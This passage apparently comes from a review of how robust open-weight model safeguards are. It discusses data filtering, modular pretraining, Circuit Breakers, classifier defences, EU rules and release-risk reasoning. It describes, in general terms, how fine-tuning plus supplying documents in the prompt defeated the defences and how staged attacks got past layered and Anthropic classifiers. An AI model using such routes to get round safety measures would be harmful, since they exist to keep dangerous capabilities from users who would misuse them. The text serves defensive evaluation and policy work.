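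Mild filtering of training data may have no measurable effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources when it trained GPT-OSS. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without this reduction. After both models had learned not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology tests. Developers who rely on filtering therefore need to test its effect, preferably against a version of the same model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

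Filtering can also keep a model from learning specific scientific knowledge that appears in few documents, but it does little to prevent insults or a general willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models trained on filtered data from the safety pretraining project and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

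*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a possible successor to filtering. The method, called GRAM, trains one model but confines knowledge of sensitive subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, to separate modules. The developer can then remove a module before release or keep it for trusted users. In a model with 800 million parameters, removing modules worked about as well as filtering. It worked much better when only part of the training data was labeled, as is probably usual for large web datasets.

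### When someone supplies the information

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well with the summary. Circuit Breakers made models worse at using the supplied text, so adding them to a filtered model covered both weaknesses.

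But none of the models, even those with both defences, withstood being fine-tuned and then asked questions with the summary supplied. Fine-tuning probably disabled Circuit Breakers, and filtering cannot stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. This combination defeated the defences without a jailbreak prompt or an activation edit, even though the models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge.

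How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the information for the model could also read it directly. That is fair when the answer is in a paper's summary. It is less reassuring if the model can combine many papers or explain them to someone without training, and multiple-choice questions do not measure those abilities.

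### Safeguards outside the model

A company that hosts its model can screen requests and answers with classifiers, watch for suspicious patterns of use, close accounts and fix weaknesses as they emerge. It can therefore argue that its service is safe even if the model sometimes fails to refuse. A company that releases weights cannot make this argument, because anyone running the model can leave out the classifiers and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

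Filtering training data can also work better for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only. If people run the model on their own computers, nothing prevents them from giving it the same documents.

External safeguards can fail too. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) used layered classifiers to cut attack success to 0% on one set of harmful requests, but an attack that targeted the layers in stages raised it to 71%. Zhu and colleagues report that the strongest automated attack they tried got past Anthropic's classifiers at least 92% of the time in a test with 25 harmful prompts, and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. A provider can at least respond to such an attack by updating its classifiers.

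### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of its documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that do must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, safety measures should also be robust against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and developers should consider how they release the model.

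Testing only the unmodified version of an open-weight model would not meet that standard. But the code leaves much of the choice of attacks to developers, and neither text specifies which interventions they must combine.

### How strict the tests should be

Wallace and colleagues argue that releasing GPT-OSS added little risk. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well as the released version, so an attacker who couldn't get GPT-OSS could have used DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 instead. The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated what these alternatives could do, and the true difference may have been even smaller. Open weights also have benefits, such as letting outside researchers study a model's internals. Much of the research on refusal directions depends on such access.

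This argument is reasonable for a single release, but it weakens when every developer uses it. Suppose each new open model scores 2 points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully call the added risk small, yet after ten releases the score has risen by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Unlike a comparison with existing models, a fixed limit on ability, set in advance, would prevent this gradual rise.

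There are other reasons for strict tests. O'Brien and colleagues say that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only six to twelve months, so an ability that a company now guards with classifiers may soon be available without them in an open-weight model. A release is also permanent, and attacks improve, so a model that withstands every attack known at its release may fail against one published a year later.

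For the most serious harms, good tests of a model's abilities would add more than further tests of its refusals. Developers can assume that someone will remove the refusals, and can then measure what the model can do with further training, tools and relevant documents. Tests of combined attacks on refusal are still useful for harms that take little skill, and for checking any developer's claim that a defence survives tampering.

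Removing the refusals costs little, but a small developer may not be able to afford to write ability tests that experts trust unless several developers share the cost.
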